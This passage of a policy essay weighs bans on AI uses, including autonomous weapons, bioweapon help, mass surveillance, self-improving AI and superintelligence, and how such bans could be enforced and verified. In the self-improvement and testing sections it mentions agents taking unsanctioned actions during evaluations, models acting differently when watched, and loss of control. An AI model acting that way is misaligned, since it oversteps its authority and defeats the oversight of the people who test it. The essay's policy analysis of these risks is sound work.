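The usual safeguard is a human supervisor, but this works only if the supervisor has time to think. If one person oversees 500 drones and each finds a target every minute, that person has about an eighth of a second to make each decision. Armies can instead limit where a weapon operates, for how long, and what it may attack. These limits work fairly well for a system that defends a ship against missiles, because a missile is easy to recognise and nobody is inside it. They work much less well for a drone looking for enemy fighters in a town, which has to tell a fighter from a farmer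 with a rifle or a soldier trying to surrender.

The severity of death doesn't by itself settle whether to ban autonomous weapons, because rifles also kill irreversibly and states haven't banned them. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restrict the rest. This seems about right under the tests, though someone who expects the software to become more careful than soldiers could reasonably prefer to restrict all autonomous weapons and ban none. Governments are still debating which weapons to permit with restrictions, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

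In early 2026, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to keep the same limits. When a supplier refuses, however, the customer can go elsewhere, which is also the weakness of company moratoriums on selling facial recognition to police.

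### Biological and chemical weapons

Two treaties already forbid states from making biological or chemical weapons, and a person who makes one commits a crime in most countries. A ban on using AI to make them would therefore add little. The proposed bans matter because they would also apply to the models and the companies that release them.

Helping someone make a nerve agent has no legitimate value, but the knowledge that lets a model help is valuable in medicine and in defence against such attacks. A question about how a virus enters lung cells could come from a student, a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Russell and colleagues concede that "advising on weapons of mass destruction" is hard to define, because whether advice is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows. The Beijing scientists' wording, that AI should not "substantially increase" people's ability to design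 such weapons, also needs a baseline, because an expert may learn nothing new from a model that would save a beginner a year of failed experiments.

The EU's rules on sexual deepfakes suggest a way to handle this. They forbid tools made for the harmful purpose and require providers of general models to install adequate safeguards. A similar law could ban any system built or offered for making these weapons, and require providers of general models to make them refuse to help. But the safeguards would have to be much better. A filter that lets through one request in 1,000 might be adequate for fake nudes, but not if one person who gets through could start an epidemic.

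When a model has the dangerous ability and its developer can't show that the safeguards are good enough, the remaining option is to forbid its release. Leading developers accepted a version of this idea at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where they promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". OpenAI's safety framework goes further and commits the company to halt development of models with a critical level of ability in cyberattacks until it has specified sufficient safeguards. This is in effect a voluntary moratorium, and OpenAI itself decides when it starts and ends.

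Few legislatures have written such rules. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, and found that prohibitions target what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. As a result, they observe, "enforcement waits on harm". Waiting is tolerable when someone misuses a photograph, because the authorities can punish the offender and deter others, but it is a poor way to deal with an epidemic.

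### Mass surveillance

Governments have long been able to collect far more messages than their staff could read. A language model removes that limit, because it can read everyone's messages and list the people who seem likely to join a strike. Facial recognition had a similar effect on camera footage, but it shows only where someone was, while messages may reveal what they think.

Untargeted surveillance therefore does harm even when it is accurate. Safeguards such as secrecy rules and audits reduce abuse by individual officials, but they don't help much when the government itself wants to find its critics. The harm may also be hard to reverse, since a government that can identify opponents early is difficult to vote out or overthrow. But surveillance has legitimate value, and a government that read every message would probably prevent some murders.

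The case for banning AI analysis of private communications depends, as with live facial recognition, on how much one values being able to live unobserved. It is strongest against analysing a whole population's communications without suspicion of anyone in particular. For searches of one suspect's messages under a warrant, licensing is enough.

The Global Call's organisers point out that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation in 2021 that calls for a ban on using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. The recommendation isn't binding, and several of those states run large surveillance programmes. All 193 could support it partly because nobody had defined "mass" surveillance. A definition as precise as the one in Montana's ban on continuous facial surveillance would be much more useful but would probably get far fewer votes.

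### AI that improves its successors

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps build a more capable AI, which then helps build the next one. Gizmodo reports that Anthropic cited internal evidence of this when it suggested that slowing global AI development "would likely be a good thing", if that were possible.

The danger is that development could outrun testing. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a new generation of models takes six months to develop and two months to test, and that each generation halves the development time of the next. The second generation takes three months and the third six weeks, so the third is ready before testers have finished with the second. After that, developers must either wait for the tests or let models that nobody has fully tested build their successors, which might inherit any hidden flaws.

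A complete ban would forbid developers to use AI in AI research at all. The losses would be very large. OpenAI has announced automated AI research as a goal, and AI does a growing part of the work at the leading laboratories. Much of this work is ordinary, useful engineering, such as finding bugs and making models cheaper to run. Safety researchers also use AI to test other models and look for signs of deception, so the ban would slow the search for better safeguards. It would also be very hard to say where AI research begins, since the same coding assistant can write a payroll program or a training program.

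The existing proposals, from the Beijing scientists and the Global Call's organisers, are much milder and object only to self-improvement without explicit human approval. Such a rule would forbid almost nothing if a developer's own staff could give the approval, because staff already decide when to train a new model. If an outside body had to give it, the rule would be a licensing requirement rather than a ban.

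Supporters of a stricter rule can answer that approval will lose its meaning, because people will eventually be approving designs they don't understand. Each step hands over only slightly more of the work, so no single step seems worth refusing, and a laboratory that reviews its models slowly may fall behind. Recent incidents give this worry some support. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers described agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs. These events are evidence that developers don't fully control their agents, but not that an agent would misuse a research job in particular.

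Automated AI research as a whole has too much legitimate value to meet the tests for a ban, and nobody yet knows how reliable the safeguards are. Letting a system design and train a more capable successor without anyone outside the project checking the result comes much closer to meeting them, because the developer gains only some weeks and the possible harm is severe. Regulators could forbid developers from using a model to build its successor until independent testers had finished testing it. In the example above, this would keep development from getting ahead of the tests, but only if the tests could detect a model that behaves well because it is being watched.

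### Superintelligence

The organisers of the superintelligence statement expect great benefits from AI tools and want to forbid only systems that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would therefore give up only the benefits that superintelligence could provide and good tools could not. Nobody knows how large those benefits are. If tools can find most of the cures, little would be lost. But about 60 million people die every year, so if only a superintelligence could cure ageing or most cancers, even a short delay would mean many more deaths.

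Opponents of superintelligence fear harm in two situations. In the first, people lose control of the system, which might lead to human extinction. In the second, the system obeys its owners perfectly, and they no longer need anyone else's work or consent, so it might do great harm even when it works as intended. Research on control would help with the first danger but could make the second worse. No developer can show that it has a method for controlling such a system, and either outcome would be hard to reverse.

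The value of waiting can be put in a simple formula. Let s be the chance that superintelligence goes well if someone builds it now, s′ the chance after a delay, and d the share of the benefit that the delay costs. If a disaster leaves nothing of value, waiting is better when:

s′(1 − d) > s

If the chance of success, s, is 80% and delay loses 5% of the benefit, research during the delay has to raise that chance above about 84%. Someone who thinks the chance is already 99% should not wait, because even certain success would not make up for the loss. The formula leaves out who benefits, and some people alive today would die before a long delay ended.

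Waiting is worthwhile only if people learn something in the meantime. Researchers can study control on existing models, which favours a moratorium. But if the important problems appear only in much more capable systems, researchers would learn little during a halt, as Gans argued about AI more generally. A moratorium that still allowed limited experiments under outside supervision would partly answer this objection, but some signatories would see those experiments as the danger they want to prevent.

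The demand for public support has a separate justification, which is that a developer that builds a superintelligence exposes everyone to its risks, including people who will never use it, so everyone can reasonably claim a say. This resembles the argument from rights, and it would apply even if the expected benefits exceeded the expected harm. But the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree. It also doesn't specify who decides when scientists have reached a consensus, so a few determined opponents could claim for decades that there was none.

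The case for banning superintelligence is strong on the tests about safeguards and irreversible harm, but people disagree about the technology's legitimate value. That makes a moratorium easier to defend than a permanent ban. The main difficulty is defining superintelligence, since nobody can check whether a system outperforms all humans until it exists. A law would have to rely on a proxy, such as the computing power used in training or test results from earlier versions, and any proxy would cover some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

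### What governments have agreed

Governments have discussed these risks much more than they have prohibited anything.

| Step | Date | Content | Prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use them | In effect, but not binding |
| US–China dialogue on AI | September 2026 | Talks on risks and a channel for reporting incidents | None |
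| Trump–Xi understanding | November 2026 | Humans should be involved in major military decisions | In effect, by Bessent's account |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | 21 November 2026 | Two more years of discussion | None |
| Guterres's calls | 23 and 24 November 2026 | A framework for AI risks within a year, and a treaty on autonomous weapons | None, but he wants binding rules on weapons |

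After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that under their understanding, AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". A drone attack that kills three people may not count as "major", even if it is one of a thousand such attacks. A general's approval of a whole campaign in the morning might also count as human involvement in everything the drones do that day. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

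The understanding still has some value, because the two countries with the most advanced AI have accepted a limit in principle while competing with each other. But Trump also told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed global AI rules, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The dialogue they set up in September was even more modest, with the purpose of "exchang[ing] views on risks and benefits" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

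The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and makes decisions by consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross jointly appealed for binding rules and called the convention's November conference the clearest path towards them (Fortune (2026)). Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries then proposed starting negotiations. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Campaigners blamed military powers such as Russia and the United States for weakening the text, and said most countries supported work towards a treaty.

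Guterres had wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to start in 2026. Two days after the talks ended, he asked governments at a summit in Barbados to develop a framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He also wants common methods for evaluating frontier models and more openness about serious incidents. These are forms of mitigation, and he has not asked for a ban on self-improvement or superintelligence.

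### The precedent of blinding lasers

States can agree on a ban despite the consensus rule. In October 1995, under the same convention, they adopted a protocol that prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. A Chinese company had begun to market one and the United States had been developing others, but no army had used them widely. The protocol took effect in 1998, and more than 100 states have joined it, including the United States, China and Russia.

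Several things made agreement easier. The drafters defined the weapon by its purpose, so armies could keep the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, and accidental blinding by these lasers doesn't break the rule. Armies gave up little, since they had many other ways to stop an enemy soldier, and generals could imagine their own soldiers coming home blind. No large industry depended on the weapons yet, and the ban didn't affect surgeons or factories that used lasers.

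The protocol's success is hard to measure. Armies have not used blinding lasers on any large scale since 1995, but they might not have wanted them much even without a ban. The protocol also doesn't forbid states to develop or possess the weapons.

A ban on machine authority to launch nuclear weapons would resemble the laser protocol in most of these respects. It would be narrow, armed forces would give up little, and it would not affect other military software. Autonomous weapons are a harder case because they are much more useful in war, and activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in some conflicts. Diplomats could still take the protocol's approach and ban only weapons designed to find and attack people, which would let navies keep their missile defences.

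The 1995 treaty is a much less helpful precedent for self-improvement and superintelligence. Large companies are already investing in the research and expect enormous benefits from it. A similar treaty would also let them develop the systems as long as nobody used them, but a superintelligence could become dangerous before anyone had decided to use it.

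## Whether a ban could be enforced on general-purpose models

An inspector enforcing a ban on one use of a general-purpose model has no separate product to look for. Police who want to scan a crowd for faces have to buy a system that does it, but someone who wants help with a nerve agent can try the same chatbot that other people use for homework. To forbid such a use, a legislature can regulate the model's users, its provider's safeguards, or whether the model may exist or be released to the public at all, and a regulator has to observe something different in each case.

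### The user, the provider and the model

Enforcing a ban on users requires evidence of what someone did with the model, and often of why they did it. If the user is an employer or a police force, there may be a contract, an invoice or a member of staff willing to complain. A private person leaves only a conversation, which the provider may delete and a regulator normally can't read without a court order.

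Searching everyone's conversations for offenders would be a form of the mass surveillance that campaigners want to forbid. It would also produce mostly false alarms, like the lists of likely offenders in predictive policing. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, 100 of them are planning an attack, and a detector catches 99 of those 100 but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 1,000 would be planning an attack. A provider can use a detector like this to refuse an answer, because a mistaken refusal does little damage, but police can't sensibly investigate 100,000 people.

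At the second point of control, the regulator looks at the provider's filters, test results and incident reports. There are far fewer providers than users, and a filter on a provider's own servers applies to every request. But showing that failures are rare takes a lot of testing. If a filter stops every one of n independent test requests, the regulator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in 100,000 requests therefore takes about 300,000 tests with no failures. That result applies only to requests like the ones tested, and a determined attacker will look for requests the testers didn't think of.

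Incident reports could fill some of the gap, but the law doesn't require the most useful ones. Schwab and colleagues describe a comparison of the EU AI Act with California's 2025 law on frontier models, which found that neither requires companies to report near misses. Neither law has a way to count related incidents together when each is too small to report. A regulator might therefore never hear about 50 failed attempts to get the same dangerous answer.

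At the third point, the regulator has to know who is training a large model and what the model can do before anyone outside the company gets it. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need huge numbers of chips. Finding out what the model can do is more difficult. Schwab and colleagues point out that training fixes a model's abilities and every product built on it inherits them, but no single application reveals them. An inspector could examine a tutoring app and a coding assistant built on the same model, find nothing wrong with either, and still not know that the model can help design a virus.

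### One prohibition in two forms

"Do not help anyone build a dangerous pathogen" can be a use ban or a capability ban.

A use ban forbids people to ask for such help and providers to give it. The provider trains the model to refuse, filters requests and answers, and perhaps checks who its customers are before allowing advanced virology questions. The regulator tests the filters and punishes providers whose safeguards are inadequate, much as the EU now does with sexual deepfakes. Vaccine researchers can keep using the model if the provider has a good way to recognise them.

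This form of the ban can't distinguish between users by intent, because a student and a terrorist can type the same question. It also fails to catch anyone who runs a model on their own computers, where no provider sees the request. If the regulator relies on punishment after the event, it learns of the worst violation only when people fall ill.

As a capability ban, the rule forbids the release of any model that gives people too much help, whatever they intend. To measure that help, testers could give beginners a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills, with half using the model and half using only ordinary reference material. The law would set a maximum increase in the success rate, and developers could not release a model that exceeded it.

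Suppose 10% of the beginners succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it. With 50 people in each group, that means five successes against ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The testers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling like this. Such a trial is expensive, and the developer may have a better model by the time it ends. Regulators will therefore be tempted to rely on written questions about biology, which are quick to mark but are weaker evidence of what a beginner could do in a laboratory.

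The capability ban doesn't account for what happens after the test, when someone may connect the model to new laboratory software or train it further on specialist data. The test may also underrate a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, and a trial with beginners can't show how much a model helps an expert. Another serious drawback is that the ban withholds the model from every vaccine researcher because of what a few other people might do.

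The two forms work better together. A regulator could use the capability test to decide how strict the safeguards must be, and forbid release only if the developer can't meet that standard. A model that adds nothing to a beginner's chances would need no special filter, while the provider of a model that adds a lot would have to check its customers and pass a much harder test of its filters. If the developer wants to publish the weights, the regulator should judge the model without its filters, since the developer can't ensure that anyone keeps them.

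### What existing rules cover

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer and found that most have so far chosen the first form. The debate over red lines has instead moved towards what models can do, so these governments would have few existing rules to build on if they agreed to an international ban on a capability.

The rules they have are mostly weak. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas that Schwab and colleagues examined: risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU requires developers to have their models evaluated. Many have set up bodies to evaluate models, but almost none of these bodies can act on what they find. A government could therefore discover that a model exceeds a dangerous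 threshold and have no legal power to stop its release.

These states have an understandable reason to regulate uses. They can't license or tax a developer in California or Beijing, but they can fine a local hospital or bank. A foreign provider can also filter a forbidden use in one country and allow it in another without changing the model, whereas removing an ability changes the product for everybody, which a developer may be unwilling to do for a small market. Schwab and colleagues think that governments can close many of the gaps at home before they agree internationally on which capabilities to prohibit. Giving the evaluation bodies some powers would be an obvious start.

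Experts were earlier more favourable to capability limits than these laws are. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 measures that providers could take. One was "prohibiting high-stakes applications", which they described as enforcing terms of use that forbid such applications, and as requiring know-your-customer checks. A provider therefore can't enforce such a ban without finding out who its users are.

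The experts rated how well each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. They also picked the combination of measures they would prefer. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible, including the ban on high-stakes applications. The eight measures that stood out on both effectiveness and preference did not include that ban, but they did include a capability limit, under which a third party sets thresholds that trigger an immediate halt to development or release. Between 51% and 78% of experts, depending on the risk, agreed that this limit would help. Agreement ranged from 70% to 91% for reporting incidents and sharing security information, and from 62% to 87% for outside audits before release.

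The survey is weak evidence about enforcement because it assumed the main points in dispute: that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. Only about 8% of the experts, or six people, came from industry. At most, the ratings show that in 2024, specialists who set enforcement aside had more confidence in outside scrutiny than in bans on particular applications.

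### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy showed in 2023 that a regulator can quickly stop a hosted service. At the end of March, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, citing privacy problems and the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after making changes. The order was a moratorium on a whole product, with conditions for lifting it, rather than a ban on one use.

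In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries, using a sample of more than 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting round internet blocks, so some people clearly evaded the ban, but the study didn't observe how many went on using ChatGPT.

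The effect on output is less certain than the figure of one half suggests. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the same economists studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and found that the suspension briefly improved the quantity and quality of less experienced programmers' work, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. A few weeks of code from 2023 can't show how much a suspension would disrupt work now, when many more people depend on AI and could switch to a rival model within minutes.

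### Models that anyone can download

An order like Italy's has no effect on a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on general benchmarks. The gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI.

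A ban that works only through hosted services therefore becomes much less effective within months. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ban stops 90% of a harmful use while only closed models are good enough for it, and 30% once an open-weight model catches up. If catching up takes six months, the ban stops an average of 45% of the use over two years. If it takes three months, the average is about 38%.

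The delay can still be useful. If a new model is good at finding flaws in software, six months gives defenders time to find and repair many of them first. The delay helps much less against a new pathogen, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. The benchmark gaps also may not apply to biology, since a model can be good at programming and poor at laboratory work.

The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people rent access from a hosting company instead of running their own copy. A regulator can require hosts to filter requests, as it does with the original developers. This would probably stop many casual offenders, but not a state or a well-funded criminal group with its own servers.

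The remaining option is to test models before developers publish the weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards. A country acting alone would achieve little. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind the closed models by Raschka's calculation. If only the United States stopped open-weight releases, China's Kimi would keep the gap between open and closed models at three months, and if only China stopped them, the gap would grow to about six. A lasting ban would need both countries, and it would take useful models away from researchers and small companies that can't afford the closed ones.

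### Company terms as private bans

Developers already forbid many uses in their licences and contracts. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) examined about 174,000 models with licences on the sharing site Hugging Face. In January 2024, 24% had a "responsible AI licence", which restricts what people may do with the model, up from 1% in September 2022. Almost all of the seven licences studied in detail had clauses on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. The licence for the language model BLOOM forbids using it to predict whether someone will commit a crime, which is broader than the EU's ban.

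These license restrictions are easy to write, but the licensor has to discover a breach and go to court to enforce them. It will rarely discover a breach when the model runs on someone else's computer. Some of the most popular models also had no such restrictions, so a user who disliked a clause could often choose another model.

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, tested a private ban against a much more powerful customer. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked the company in autumn 2025 to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that its model, Claude,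 was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible.

The court record also shows that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the restrictions, which were "a purely contractual limit", and couldn't directly see how the department used the model. The military version recorded risk scores for requests, but Anthropic had no access to them. If the department had quietly broken the contract, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak.

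When Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a risk to the military supply chain under two different laws. On 27 August 2026, a court in California struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained" models shutting down during military operations. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse wrote in late November that the court probably would.

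Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not make the two uses illegal. The California court accepted that the department may choose any supplier it likes, and by May the department had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The department's position also has some merit, since voters can't remove a company's executives if they dislike the limits those executives set on the armed forces. This is a reason for Congress to decide which uses to forbid. A statute would bind every supplier, so the department couldn't avoid it by changing contractors.

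### Voluntary pledges

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

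The companies have since agreed that by 31 December they will form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls, and that by 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards for those controls. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each company also hires its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason not to displease it.

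Ten companies and six countries have signed the November 2026 Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

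As these reports describe them, neither agreement forbids a particular use of AI. Auditors and incident alerts could still help enforce a future ban by giving regulators information they now lack. A law could later require the same audits, let the regulator choose the auditor, and set a penalty for a bad result. The White House accord leaves room for such a law with a vague reference to future "laws or regulations".

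### What states could verify

A state that gives up a use of AI will want to know whether its rivals have done the same. The traces that a forbidden activity leaves vary widely:

| Activity | Possible traces | What they may not show |
|---|---|---|
| Training a very large model | Chip purchases, buildings, electricity use | What the model can do |
| Letting a model build its successor | Computing records, staff testimony | Whether people really checked the work |
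| Autonomous attacks on people | Wreckage, video, patterns of strikes | Whether a person approved each target |
| AI analysis of a population's messages | Contracts, bulk data transfers, leaks | What officials search for |
| Help with a biological weapon | Provider's logs, orders for materials | Requests to a privately run model |
| Machine authority to launch nuclear weapons | Almost none before a launch | Whether the software can act alone |

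Training is the easiest of these to observe from outside. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check it. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep enough records to prove to inspectors which training run had produced it. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that nobody could build a secret stock. Inspectors could check the run against agreed rules without requiring the developer to publish the model.

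The system would need chip makers to cooperate and would have to deal with the many chips already in use. A limit on computing power also weakens over time. California's law defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year (a hypothetical rate), a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need an eighth of that in three years and fall below the limit. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to inspect many more developers.

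Uses are harder to verify than training, because a finished model can run on far fewer chips than it took to train. Two identical drones may run the same software, with one set to wait for a human decision and the other set to attack without one. An operator could change the setting after an inspection. Sealed records of each decision would help if inspectors could trust them, but few armies would let a rival read them during a war.

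A treaty can exist without good verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it. How much this matters depends on what a state would gain by cheating, so an unverified promise about nuclear launch is more reassuring than one about autonomous drones. A state that believed it could control a superintelligence might have the strongest reason to cheat, but for now it would need large data centres, which are the easiest for other states to detect.
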